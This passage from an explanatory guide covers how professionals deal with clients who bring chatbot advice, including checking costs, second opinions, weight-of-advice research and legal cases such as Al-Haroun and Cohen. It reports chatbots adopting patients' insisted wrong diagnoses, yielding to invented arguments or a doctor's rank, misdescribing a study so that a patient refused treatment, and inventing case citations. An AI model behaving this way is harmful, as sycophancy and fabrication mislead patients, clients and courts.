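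The calculation also assumes that the check would find the mistake. If it would catch only four mistakes in five, the £600 falls to £480, which still justifies spending £250. A sensible adviser starts with the cheapest check that could settle the point. Looking up a case takes five minutes, and if the case exists but concerns a different kind of contract, two hours of research may be unnecessary.

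An adviser on a fixed fee isn't paid extra to check a chatbot's claim, and the client bears most of the loss if an error is missed, so an adviser who thinks only of their own costs will check too little. An allowance in the engagement letter for reading chatbot material reduces that conflict. Once it runs out, the client can decide whether a further check is worth its price.

Doctors can't measure every loss in money, and in medicine a check can itself do harm. A scan for an unlikely cancer may find a harmless lump and lead to a biopsy. Looking through a patient's medicines for a dangerous interaction takes two minutes and carries no such risk, so a doctor should do it even if the chatbot's warning is probably wrong. If the claim suggests a possible emergency, the doctor should deal with that possibility before investigating the chatbot's source.

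Some disagreements remain after the adviser has checked every fact. A lawyer can look up a deadline, but not whether a particular client should accept £40,000 to settle a claim. A client who still doubts the lawyer's judgement may need a second opinion.

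## Getting a second opinion

Suppose a lawyer recommends settling a claim for £40,000, but the client, after consulting a chatbot, thinks the claim is worth £60,000. A second opinion, meaning a fresh assessment by another qualified adviser, may help. It is most useful for decisions that depend on judgement and are hard to undo, such as settling a claim or having an operation.

The adviser should usually be the one to suggest a second opinion. James Naessens, a researcher at the Mayo Clinic, wants to encourage second opinions "when the provider is not certain". But clients often can't tell that their adviser is uncertain, and those who trust the adviser rarely ask. In *Choice of oncologist and influencing factors*, which covered 110 people in a pancreatic cancer registry, patients who trusted their first oncologist had less than a tenth of the odds of seeing another. Greenfield, Shmueli and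 colleagues (2021) found in *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* that patients with less education and lower incomes were also less likely to seek a second opinion.

Second opinions take time. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* found a median gap of 97 days between the last appointment with the previous doctor and the first with the new one. A lawyer facing a deadline should start the claim before getting a second opinion.

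Even a good second opinion may come too late if the client already firmly believes the chatbot. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025, an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study that the AI cited and misdescribed. Both contradicted the AI, but Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him. An adviser should therefore suggest a second opinion early, and ask beforehand what the new adviser would have to say to change the client's mind.

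### Keeping the second adviser independent

A second adviser who knows the first answer may drift towards it. Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues, in *Do first opinions affect second opinions?* (2012), gave 332 Israeli doctors eight invented cases and told some of them what another doctor had recommended. Orthopaedic surgeons who knew that the other doctor favoured intervention had about 1.4 times the odds of choosing more interventional treatment themselves. The neurologists showed no clear effect. *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making* found that radiologists can overlook breast cancer on a mammogram when they have seen an earlier reader's assessment.

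The client and the first adviser should write the request together. It should include the facts, the documents, what the client wants to achieve and an open question, such as "What would you expect a court to award, and how likely is the claim to succeed?" Asking "Is £40,000 too low?" would reveal the offer and the client's suspicion. Once the second lawyer has written down a range, they can see the offer and the first lawyer's reasoning, and explain any difference. They need to see that reasoning because the first lawyer may have noticed something they missed. Similarly, a doctor can look at a scan before reading the report on it.

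Professional courtesy can also make a second opinion less independent. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026), a review of 60 publications, describes interviews with 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists. When they gave second opinions, they avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. A client may do better with someone who doesn't depend on the first adviser for work. Conversely, a second adviser who hopes to take over the case may be tempted to find fault. Paying a fixed fee for the opinion alone reduces that temptation.

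Mentioning a second opinion can change the first one. Americans for BGU's *Second Opinions May Be Influenced by the First Doctor’s Opinion* reports that orthopaedic surgeons recommended more conservative treatment, such as physiotherapy, when they knew the patient would later see another doctor. A patient who wants the surgeon's usual recommendation could wait to hear it before mentioning a second opinion.

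### How often the second opinion differs

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) compared the diagnoses 286 patients had received in primary care with their final diagnoses at the Mayo Clinic. The two matched for 36 patients (12%). The clinic refined the diagnosis for 188 (66%) and reached a distinctly different one for 62 (21%).

Mayo reported in a press release that as many as 88% of patients who come for a second opinion or to confirm a diagnosis go home with a new or refined one. Three quarters of those are refinements, which are a normal result of sending a patient to a specialist. The sample was also unusual, because it included every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant and an equal number of randomly chosen referrals by physicians. The study excluded patients whose primary care clinician felt sure enough not to refer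 them.

*Patient-Initiated Second Opinions* (Payne, Singh and colleagues, 2014) found seven studies with data on how often the second opinions patients sought agreed with the first. The second opinion typically confirmed the first, but 10% to 62% of second opinions brought a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. Treatment advice differed more often than the diagnosis. One review that Jahanzeb covers found that 12% to 69% of the second opinions cancer patients sought brought a change.

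The table compares Mayo's result with those from three other groups of patients. Jahanzeb reports on a large American programme open to patients with any condition. *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* compared the first surgeon's diagnosis with one agreed by two other specialists. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* counted only changes expected to affect a patient's illness or prognosis.

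| Patients | Number | Different diagnosis | Different treatment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Primary care referrals to Mayo | 286 | 21% | Not reported |
| American programme, all conditions | 6,791 | 15% | 37% |
| Cancer and blood patients in that programme | 588 | 5% | 27% |
| Patients with spinal conditions | 485 | 47% | 66% of those advised to have surgery |
| Patients at a cancer centre | 120 | 11% | 35% |

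These studies define a change differently, but which patients they include probably matters as much. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, the review that gives the 66% figure, also includes a study in which the two diagnoses agreed 96% of the time. In a study of 684 men with prostate cancer, the diagnosis changed in 41% of cases when a urologist had asked for the second opinion and 25% when the patient had, presumably because doctors ask about the cases that puzzle them. The 97-day study is an extreme example, because only 15% of its 173 patients had a diagnosis when referred.

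These figures are also easy to misread. Greenfield and colleagues write in their abstract that disagreements could have had a major impact on patients in up to 58% of cases. The number comes from a lung cancer study that found 91 disagreements among 188 patients, 53 of them potentially major. Those 53 are 58% of the disagreements, but Jahanzeb gives the share of cases as 28%.

Few studies establish which opinion was right. Payne and colleagues concluded the accuracy of the second opinion is generally unknown. All 33 studies in Greenfield's review were observational, with no control group, and none looked for unintended consequences. Naessens treats Mayo's 21% as patients who may have been completely misdiagnosed, which assumes the later diagnosis was correct. That is often reasonable, since a specialist clinic can do more tests, but the study didn't check whether the later diagnoses were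 correct.

The cancer centre study went further than most because its reviewers judged whether each change was likely to matter to the patient, though they judged expected effects rather than actual outcomes. A German study of 164 patients with breast or gynaecological cancer compared first consultations with guidelines. It found that 35% didn't comply, and that second opinions improved care in 57% of cases. But a changed recommendation can also be worse. Among 238 men with prostate cancer, urologists recommended surgery to 71% at the first opinion and 91% at the second, and the increase included men with low-risk disease, who may not need an operation.

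All of these studies are medical, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to law, tax or architecture. A second accountant usually works from the same records and statute as the first, while a second doctor may have a new scan. A disagreement between accountants is therefore likely to be about interpretation or an overlooked fact. Two lawyers valuing the same claim are more like two doctors choosing a treatment, who often disagree, and neither may be clearly wrong.

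### How people weigh advice

Psychologists measure how far advice moves someone with a number called the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the client starts at £60,000, hears the lawyer's figure of £40,000 and moves to £52,000. The weight of advice is (52,000 − 60,000) ÷ (40,000 − 60,000), or 0.4. A weight of zero would mean the client ignored the lawyer, and a weight of one would mean the client adopted the lawyer's figure.

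Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people to measure how far people move from their own estimate toward an adviser's. On average, people moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. If two independent estimates are equally good, it makes sense to move halfway, because averaging them tends to reduce the error, and people who move less give their own view too much weight. A client facing an expert should normally move more than halfway.

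One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for anyone else's. If an adviser gives only a figure, the client still doesn't know the reasons behind it. The lawyer could instead show the client how £40,000 follows from the lost earnings, the medical evidence and the chance of losing.

Researchers have found both "algorithm aversion", where people trust a computer's advice too little, and "algorithm appreciation", where they trust it too much. The label on the advice may not make much difference by itself. In an experiment in Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people on a university course made forecasts for an imaginary city. The average weight of advice, which measures how far people moved towards the advice, was 0.41 for advice labelled as a personal AI's and 0.44 for advice labelled as a human expert's. A second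 way of calculating it gave 0.55 for both. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports that people changed their estimates in similar ways when identical advice was labelled human or AI.

In a real conversation, a chatbot can argue. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an adviser. Participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, not professionals, and expertise may reverse the result. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated experts' advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures, including how well it fitted the person's situation.

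A client who praises a chatbot's advice may still follow their lawyer's. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT rated their adviser as more trustworthy and more inclined to agree with them than those who talked to another person did. The average planned donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences were not statistically significant.

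Clients also have little chance to learn whether a chatbot deserves their trust. A client who settles a claim, for example, never finds out what the court would have awarded. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants did not learn to discount what they heard from the AI that had been wrong.

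Liu and Sinchaisri also work out that an adviser whose only aim was to steer the client's final decision would exaggerate in the opposite direction from the chatbot. A lawyer who believes a claim is worth £40,000 and expects the chatbot to say £60,000 would say £20,000, so that a client who averages the two ends up at £40,000. In their experiment, a version of this tactic cut the average forecasting error from 30.3 to 24.9, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. A lawyer should not try this, because a client who never asks the chatbot would be left with £20,000, and the lawyer would have misstated their own opinion. It is safer and more honest to say £40,000 and explain why a chatbot might suggest more.

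### When the adviser and the chatbot disagree

A chatbot is much cheaper and faster than a second adviser, so clients will use one for a second opinion whether or not their adviser approves. If the chatbot and the adviser disagree, how much that should worry the client depends on how accurate each one is.

Some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether an insurance policy covers a burst pipe. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 such questions if the adviser were right 90% of the time, the chatbot were right 80% of the time, and their mistakes were independent. It also shows what would change if the chatbot were right 95% of the time.

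| Outcome | Chatbot right 80% of the time | Chatbot right 95% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 720 | 855 |
| Only the adviser right | 180 | 45 |
| Only the chatbot right | 80 | 95 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 5 |

The adviser disagrees with the weaker chatbot on 260 questions and is right on 180 of them, or 69%. With no change in skill, the adviser disagrees with the stronger chatbot on 140 questions and is right on only 45, or 32%.

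Even the weaker chatbot provides some information. Before anyone consults it, the adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 31% if the chatbot disagrees with the adviser and falls to just under 3% if it agrees. If the client instead asked a second human adviser who is also right 90% of the time, and the two disagreed, each would be equally likely to be right. The client would then need to compare their reasons or ask a third adviser.

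In practice, nobody knows either percentage for the client's question, and accuracy varies widely between chatbots and subjects. Many questions also have more than two possible answers, so the adviser and the chatbot can disagree and both be wrong. The calculation fails in other ways too, depending on how the client used the chatbot.

The chatbot may have had fewer facts than the adviser. If that reduces its accuracy to 50%, the same as a coin toss, the adviser is still right in 90% of disagreements. If the client left the same fact out of both conversations, the adviser and the chatbot may make the same mistake, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

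A client who asks a chatbot a leading question can get their own belief back as if it were an independent opinion. Manoranjan and colleagues had a simulated patient describe 1,391 medical cases to nine AI models and then insist on a wrong diagnosis, without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23% of the time. The rate was 43% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed. The two strongest models did better, but when the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 still adopted it in 11% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 16%.

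Questioning a chatbot's diagnosis without suggesting another can also sway its answer. Mild doubt alone changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who argued for a specific disease did. If a client types "are you sure?" and gets a new answer, the chatbot may only be responding to the doubt.

Showing the chatbot the adviser's answer first causes a different problem. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models medical exam questions and then a doctor's contrary view. A plausible but invented argument for a wrong answer overturned about 30% of the answers that the models had got right. At that rate, in the left-hand column of the table, the chatbot would side with the adviser on 24 of the 80 questions that only the chatbot had got right. The client would hear two opinions agree and have no reason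 to look further.

The doctor's rank mattered as well. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the doctor's answer 14.4% of the time when told it came from a specialist, and 3.5% when told it came from a medical student. A client who types "my consultant says" can therefore influence the reply.

Finally, the client may have asked the chatbot several times and brought in only the answer that disagreed with the adviser. If the 80% chatbot answers five times, with independent errors, it will disagree with a correct adviser at least once about two thirds of the time. When the client reports a disagreement, the adviser would then be right 86% of the time, compared with 69% if the client had asked once. Repeated answers from the same chatbot are not fully independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but the adviser should still ask how many times the client tried.

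### A fairer way to ask a chatbot

A chatbot's second opinion is more useful if the adviser and client write the question together. They should include the facts that hurt the client's position, give the country and date, and leave out names and the adviser's confidential advice. They should also start a new conversation with any memory feature switched off, so that the client's earlier complaints don't affect the answer.

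For the £40,000 claim, the client could describe the accident, injuries, earnings and evidence without saying who is asking or what the other side has offered. They could then ask, "What are the strongest arguments for a high award and for a low one? Which of these facts matter most, and what else would you need to know?" The last question lets the chatbot ask for something the client forgot.

After saving that answer, they can give the chatbot the lawyer's reasoning in general terms, without confidential details or any mention of the lawyer's seniority. Good reasons can help a chatbot correct a mistake. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o corrected 58% of its wrong answers when a medical student gave the right answer with a valid explanation, but only 36% when a specialist gave the right answer alone. If the chatbot changes its answer, the lawyer should check whether it identified an actual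 flaw in the first one or merely agreed with the lawyer.

Arguments for both sides can be hard to use. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a few doctors were confused or uncomfortable when an AI offered several conflicting treatments, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A list of possibilities can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, when the leading diagnosis on a list was incorrect, doctors followed it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for an incorrect diagnosis in the AI's standard answer.

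Those doctors were working in their own field, and a client will probably find it harder to choose between two well-argued cases. So the adviser should go through the answer with the client and pick out the facts each side depends on. In the £40,000 claim, the chatbot's answer might show that the high figure depends on the client never returning to work. If the lawyer has assumed a return within a year, they can ask the client's doctor which is more likely. If the lawyer and client still disagree about the value, they can send the second lawyer the doctor's answer and the other facts, but leave out their own figures and the chatbot's.

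## Deciding what to do when the client insists

Some clients still want to do what the chatbot suggested after getting a second opinion. The adviser can follow the instruction, follow it after a written warning, refuse to take that one step, or end the engagement. A lawyer who refuses to make one argument, for example, can still run the rest of the case. An adviser who is tired of arguing may overlook the two middle options.

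The adviser's decision depends on who has the right to decide, whether the request is lawful and within professional standards, and whether it could harm anyone besides the client. Whether the client is making a mistake matters less than advisers might expect. Clients who understand the risks may make bad decisions about their own affairs, but they can't accept the risk of a house without a safe way out on behalf of the people who will sleep there. The table applies these criteria to some invented requests.

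| What the client wants | Who decides | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| To use a paint colour the architect dislikes | Client | Follow it |
| To reject a reasonable settlement offer | Client | Warn in writing, then follow it |
| To stop taking a statin | Patient | Explain the risk and respect the decision |
| To have antibiotics for a cold | Doctor, once the patient has asked | Refuse and explain |
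| To cite a case nobody can find | Lawyer | Refuse that step |
| To leave out a fire door the law requires | Neither can waive it | Refuse that step |
| To claim a family holiday as a business trip | Neither can make it true | Refuse, and stop acting if the client persists |

It may be worth trying once more to reach agreement. In a column republished by Xira, the lawyer Stephen Embry describes a criminal lawyer who works with clients to improve the questions they ask the chatbot. That lawyer says the improved answer often matches his advice. But a lawyer who knows which answer he wants can steer a chatbot as easily as the client did.

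### Treatment a patient asks for

Patients can refuse treatment but can't make a doctor provide it, according to *Decision making and consent*, the guidance for British doctors from their regulator, the General Medical Council. If a patient stops a medicine on a chatbot's advice, the doctor may check that they understand the consequences but must respect the decision. The doctor must not assume that a patient lacks the capacity to decide just because the decision seems unwise.

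If a patient asks for a treatment that the doctor thinks is against their clinical interests, the doctor should find out why they want it, what they think it involves and what they expect from it. The answers may show that the treatment would serve the patient's needs after all. If they don't, the doctor should not provide it, even if the patient signs a disclaimer, but should explain why, discuss other options and mention the right to a second opinion. *Elective surgery risk*, published by MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, advises being "clear and firm" about the reasons for declining.

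A doctor who recommends a treatment needs the patient's informed consent, meaning agreement after hearing the material risks and the reasonable alternatives. The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, was worried about whether she could deliver her baby vaginally. Her obstetrician did not tell her about the 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, because the obstetrician believed that women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

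The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

A chatbot can therefore increase what a doctor has to discuss. Suppose a singer needs a thyroid operation, and a chatbot tells her about a small risk to her voice. When she asks the surgeon about it, the surgeon learns that the risk matters to her. The court said that a patient's questions are plainly relevant to what the doctor must disclose, and that it would be a mistake to treat patients as uninformed, since they can find reliable medical information online.

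In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court decided which alternatives count as reasonable. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital with chest pain. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, did not suggest anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because McCulloch had no pain when she saw him and no clear diagnosis of pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs.

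The court unanimously rejected the claim. It said that a doctor who rules out a treatment need not mention it if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. If ten treatments are possible and the doctor properly rules out six, the doctor must discuss the other four, with their risks and advantages. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) points out that a doctor can't describe only the option he or she prefers.

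The family's lawyers objected that, under this rule, information about some treatments might never reach the patient. Today a patient may get all ten options from a chatbot and ask about one of the six. *McCulloch* concerned a treatment that the patient had not raised, but the General Medical Council's guidance on requests covers those that patients do raise. Labinjoh had done something similar. The Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2024) records that she discussed draining the fluid around McCulloch's heart with a needle, a procedure he already knew about. She did not consider it a reasonable option and advised him against it.

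The rule also means that a chatbot's advice and a doctor's can differ and both be reasonable. Some doctors would have given McCulloch the anti-inflammatory drugs. When opinion is divided like this, a doctor who declines a request should tell the patient that some colleagues would agree to it, so that the patient can judge whether a second opinion is worthwhile.

### How requests change what doctors prescribe

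Doctors sometimes depart from their own judgement when a patient asks for something. The best evidence is a randomised trial, *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues, 2005), in which trained actors made 298 unannounced visits to 152 American family doctors and general internists. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors, and they suspected an actor in only 13% of visits.

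Half of the roles were patients with major depression, and the others were patients with adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event that often passes without medication. For each diagnosis, some actors asked for a specific brand of antidepressant, some asked about medication in general, and some made no request.

| Actor's request | Major depression: prescribed an antidepressant | Adjustment disorder: prescribed an antidepressant | Major depression: minimally acceptable care |
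|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Specific brand | 53% | 55% | 90% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% | 98% |
| None | 31% | 10% | 56% |

Requests helped the actors portraying major depression. Of those who made no request, 44% left without even minimally acceptable care, which the researchers defined as an antidepressant, a mental health referral or a follow-up appointment within two weeks. This definition somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because any antidepressant prescription counted as acceptable care. But a request may also have prompted doctors to consider depression. NIMH's *Actor patients requests for medications boost prescribing for depression* reports that doctors considered and recorded a mental health diagnosis for 88% of the actors portraying major depression who asked for medication, compared with 65% of those who did not.

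Requests for antidepressants would probably have harmed real patients with adjustment disorder. Asking for a brand by name raised the chance of getting an antidepressant from 10% to 55%, and many of those prescriptions would have caused side effects for little benefit.

Whether requests do more good than harm depends on who makes them. Suppose 20 patients with major depression and 80 with adjustment disorder all ask about medication in general. At the trial's rates, their requests would lead to nine extra prescriptions for major depression and about 23 for adjustment disorder. If they all asked for a brand by name, there would be about four extra prescriptions for major depression and 36 for adjustment disorder. A patient who has read about a drug on a chatbot would do better to ask "Could medication help?" than to ask for the drug by name.

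The trial predates chatbots, and its actors were imitating people who had seen advertisements. A chatbot can also advise against a drug, as the one in the Chinese hospital trial often did with antibiotics. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a review, argues that patients influence doctors less often by making requests than in subtler ways, such as how they describe their symptoms, and that doctors are more likely to miss this.

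A doctor can guard against both effects by deciding what they would recommend to a patient with the same symptoms who hadn't requested anything, and changing that recommendation only in response to a new fact or argument. The same test would work for an accountant whose client proposes a clever deduction.

### Which decisions belong to a lawyer's client

American states base their conduct rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under Rule 1.2, the client decides the aims of the case and whether to settle. A criminal defendant also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. The lawyer must consult the client about how to pursue those aims. According to the official commentary, clients normally defer to lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and concern for others who might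 be harmed.

In England, a solicitor acts only on instructions from the client or someone authorised to speak for them, so the decision to settle is the client's. If a client turns down £40,000 because a chatbot said £60,000, the lawyer should warn them that this may be an expensive mistake, then carry on with the case as well as possible.

The client can't instruct a lawyer to mislead the court or make a hopeless argument. ABA Model Rule 3.1 requires arguments to have a non-frivolous basis in law and fact. It allows a good-faith argument for changing the law, and lets a criminal defence lawyer make the prosecution prove every element of its case. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025) sets out the English rules. Solicitors may put forward only what is "properly arguable", barristers may not draft a document containing an argument they don't consider properly arguable, and neither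 may mislead the court.

These rules still allow weak arguments. If a client brings a chatbot's reading of a contract and the lawyer thinks it has a one in five chance of succeeding, the lawyer can explain the odds and the cost, and argue it if the client wants. If the reading contradicts a binding decision and the client has no serious ground for challenging it, the lawyer has to refuse to argue it.

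### Al-Haroun: a solicitor relies on his client's research

Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company over a financing agreement. In April 2025, a High Court judge, Mrs Justice Dias, gave the defendants more time to file evidence, and Al-Haroun applied to overturn her order. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain of Primus Solicitors, both filed witness statements citing many legal authorities, some of which were fake. A barrister had seen the documents and advised against the application, but had not pointed out the fake authorities.

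Dias dismissed the application. Eighteen of the 45 citations before her were to cases that did not exist, and many of the real cases did not support the points they were cited for. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Dias herself. Al-Haroun said he had used public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and had been completely confident in the results. He apologised and tried to clear his solicitor of blame. Hussain admitted he had used his client's research without checking it.

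Sharp, who gave the court's judgment, accepted that neither man meant to mislead anyone. But she called it "extraordinary" that Hussain was relying on his client for legal research, and found "a lamentable failure to comply with the basic requirement to check". The client's mistakes did not excuse him. The court did not start contempt proceedings, because Hussain had not known the cases were false. It referred him and his firm to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, to which he had already reported himself.

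The court heard the case together with that of Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man whose barrister, Sarah Forey, had cited five non-existent cases in his claim against Haringey council. No client research was involved, and Forey denied using AI, but one of her arguments would appeal to any client whose chatbot has invented a case. She said the legal principles were sound, and her side compared the false citations to the wrong label on a tin of the right product. Sharp said this "entirely misses the point".

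Even when the principle is sound, the lawyer has to find a real authority for it or leave it out. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, updated its *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* (2024) in November 2025, after this judgment. The guidance says that barristers remain completely responsible for what they submit, whichever tools anyone used to prepare it.

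### Cohen: a client's cases from Google Bard

An American lawyer made much the same mistake and escaped punishment (Furman, 2024, *United States of America v. Michael Cohen*). Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, had served a prison sentence and wanted the court to end his supervised release early. His lawyer, David Schwartz, sent him a draft motion in November 2023. Cohen showed it to another lawyer, Danya Perry, who suggested citing earlier cases in which courts had granted such requests.

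Cohen found three cases on Google Bard, a chatbot later renamed Gemini, and emailed them to Schwartz with summaries. He said he had taken Bard for a "super-charged search engine" and had trusted Schwartz to check the results. Schwartz thought the cases came from Perry, whose reputation he respected, so he did not look them up. None of the cases existed, but the prosecutors did not notice when they responded to the motion. Perry noticed when she joined the case, and told the court she could not verify them.

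Furman called the citations "embarrassing and certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent". But because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he could impose them only if Schwartz had acted in bad faith, and he found that Schwartz had made an honest mistake. Cohen had been entitled to rely on his lawyer, and it would have been irrational for him to supply cases he knew were fake. Furman denied the motion for other reasons, mainly Cohen's recent testimony that he had lied when he pleaded guilty to tax evasion.

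The outcomes differed more because of the rules than because of the lawyers' conduct. Hussain and Schwartz were both honest but careless. The English court, however, could refer a careless solicitor to his regulator without finding bad faith. Neither result gives lawyers a reason to trust a client's research.

Schwartz told the court he would have researched the cases if he had known that Cohen had found them. Any firm could guard against this by writing the source of each authority beside it in the draft, though that would not have helped Hussain, who knew where his client's research came from. Cohen did not need Bard's cases. The point they were cited for was uncontroversial, and Perry's later filing cited many real decisions that supported it.

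### Ending the engagement

Under the American Bar Association's Rule 1.16, a lawyer must withdraw if continuing would break the law or the conduct rules. A lawyer may also withdraw if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with. If the case is already in court, the lawyer may need the judge's permission. A lawyer who withdraws must take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice, handing over papers and returning unearned fees.

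An English solicitor generally needs a good reason to stop acting for a client and must give reasonable notice. In *Richard Buxton v Mills-Owens* (2010), a client wanted his solicitors to argue the merits of a planning decision in an appeal that could succeed only on a point of law. The Court of Appeal held that the solicitors were entitled to stop acting and to be paid for the work they had done.

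Withdrawing can still hurt a client badly. Al-Haroun's solicitors withdrew on May 30, 2025, less than three weeks before a hearing on whether his claim could continue. According to Foxton (2025), in *Hamad Al Haroun v Qatar National Bank QPSC & Anor*, Al-Haroun said they left because of "financial and logistical constraints" and that their sudden departure had made it harder to engage his expert on Qatari law. He represented himself and lost the whole claim. A lawyer might not have saved it, since Foxton said he would otherwise have halted the case in favour of the Qatari courts. But a client who loses a lawyer just before a hearing may have only the chatbot for help.

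An adviser should leave over a disagreement only when refusing the particular step isn't enough. If the client accepts that the lawyer won't cite an unverified case, the lawyer doesn't need to leave. If the client threatens to send it to the judge anyway, or has stopped believing anything the lawyer says, the relationship has probably ended already. The lawyer should then give the client a list of deadlines and a short account of where the matter stands, which the next lawyer will need.

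### When an accountant can sign the return

American tax law lets a paid preparer sign a return that takes a doubtful position, provided the position has enough legal support. It normally needs "substantial authority", meaning the legal sources supporting it are substantial compared with those against it. A position with only a "reasonable basis" is acceptable if the return properly discloses it. Tax shelters must meet a stricter test. A preparer who signs a return that falls below the required standard risks a penalty of $1,000 or half the fee for the return, whichever is greater, and more if the conduct was wilful or reckless.

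The regulations give no percentages, but practitioners often put substantial authority at about a 40% chance of success and a reasonable basis at about 20%. Suppose a chatbot tells a café owner that she can deduct $20,000 of building work this year instead of spreading the cost over many years. If the accountant thinks the deduction has a 50% chance of being upheld, they can sign the return. At 25%, they can sign if she agrees to disclose the position, though she may dislike drawing attention to it. At 10%, they have to refuse, even if she offers to sign a letter accepting all the blame.

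The accountant can't count the chatbot's answer as authority when estimating those chances, but can count a real case that the chatbot found. The regulations list what qualifies as authority, including statutes, court cases and official rulings, and exclude even the opinions of tax professionals.

Treasury rules let tax practitioners rely in good faith on the facts a client gives them, but they must ask questions if the information looks wrong, inconsistent or incomplete. So an accountant can accept the owner's word that she paid the builder in March, but not her word on what the tax code allows. Hussain would have avoided his trouble by making the same distinction.

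The main British accountancy and tax bodies share a code called *Professional Conduct in Relation to Taxation*. It requires tax planning to be based on a realistic assessment of the facts and a credible view of the law. If a client refuses to correct a return that the adviser knows is wrong, the adviser should stop acting for them. The client can still file a return without the adviser's help, but is then responsible for its contents.

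### When the design changes

Much of a building is a matter of taste, so an architect will often follow the client's wishes. But when a change affects safety, cost or performance, the architect's duty of skill and care can include a duty to warn, even if the idea was someone else's. In *Plant Construction v Clive Adams* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that a subcontractor should have warned about temporary roof supports that it knew were dangerous, although the building owner's engineer had specified them. The case concerned a builder, but an architect who sees an obvious danger in a chatbot's design is unlikely to face a more lenient rule.

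A warning is not enough if the result would be illegal. England's building regulations require designers to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a building built to their design would comply. So an architect has to refuse to draw a staircase that breaks the rules, even if the client clearly accepts the risk.

Architects should also warn clients promptly about cost. Beale & Co's *Key themes and practical risk management points*, a table of court cases for architects, includes *Riva Properties v Foster + Partners*, in which clients recovered damages after relying on advice that the architects could bring costs down to fit the funding. If a chatbot tells a client that an extension will cost £100,000 and the architect expects £180,000, the architect should say so before drawing anything. Reassuring the client that the cost can probably be trimmed later is dangerous unless someone has worked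 out how.

*Burgess v Lejonvarn* is relevant to anyone whose friend asks them to glance at a chatbot's plans. An architect had helped with a neighbour's garden project for free. The courts held that an architect can owe a professional duty without a contract or a fee, though the negligence claim later failed on the facts.

A case in which the architect, not the client, changed the design shows most clearly what an architect should record. In the High Court case *Freeborn & Anor v Marcal (t/a Dan Marcal Architects)* (2019), Philip Freeborn and Christina Goldie had hired Dan Marcal to convert the pool hall of their north London home. The plans included a glass cinema room high above the pool, according to *Homeowners Secure £500,000 Judgment Against Negligent Architect* (2019) by Healys, the couple's solicitors. The couple expected something sleek and modern. The judge found that Marcal "went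 on a frolic of his own" and produced a "wonky industrial design", according to Addleshaw Goddard's *The perils of not getting it down on paper*.

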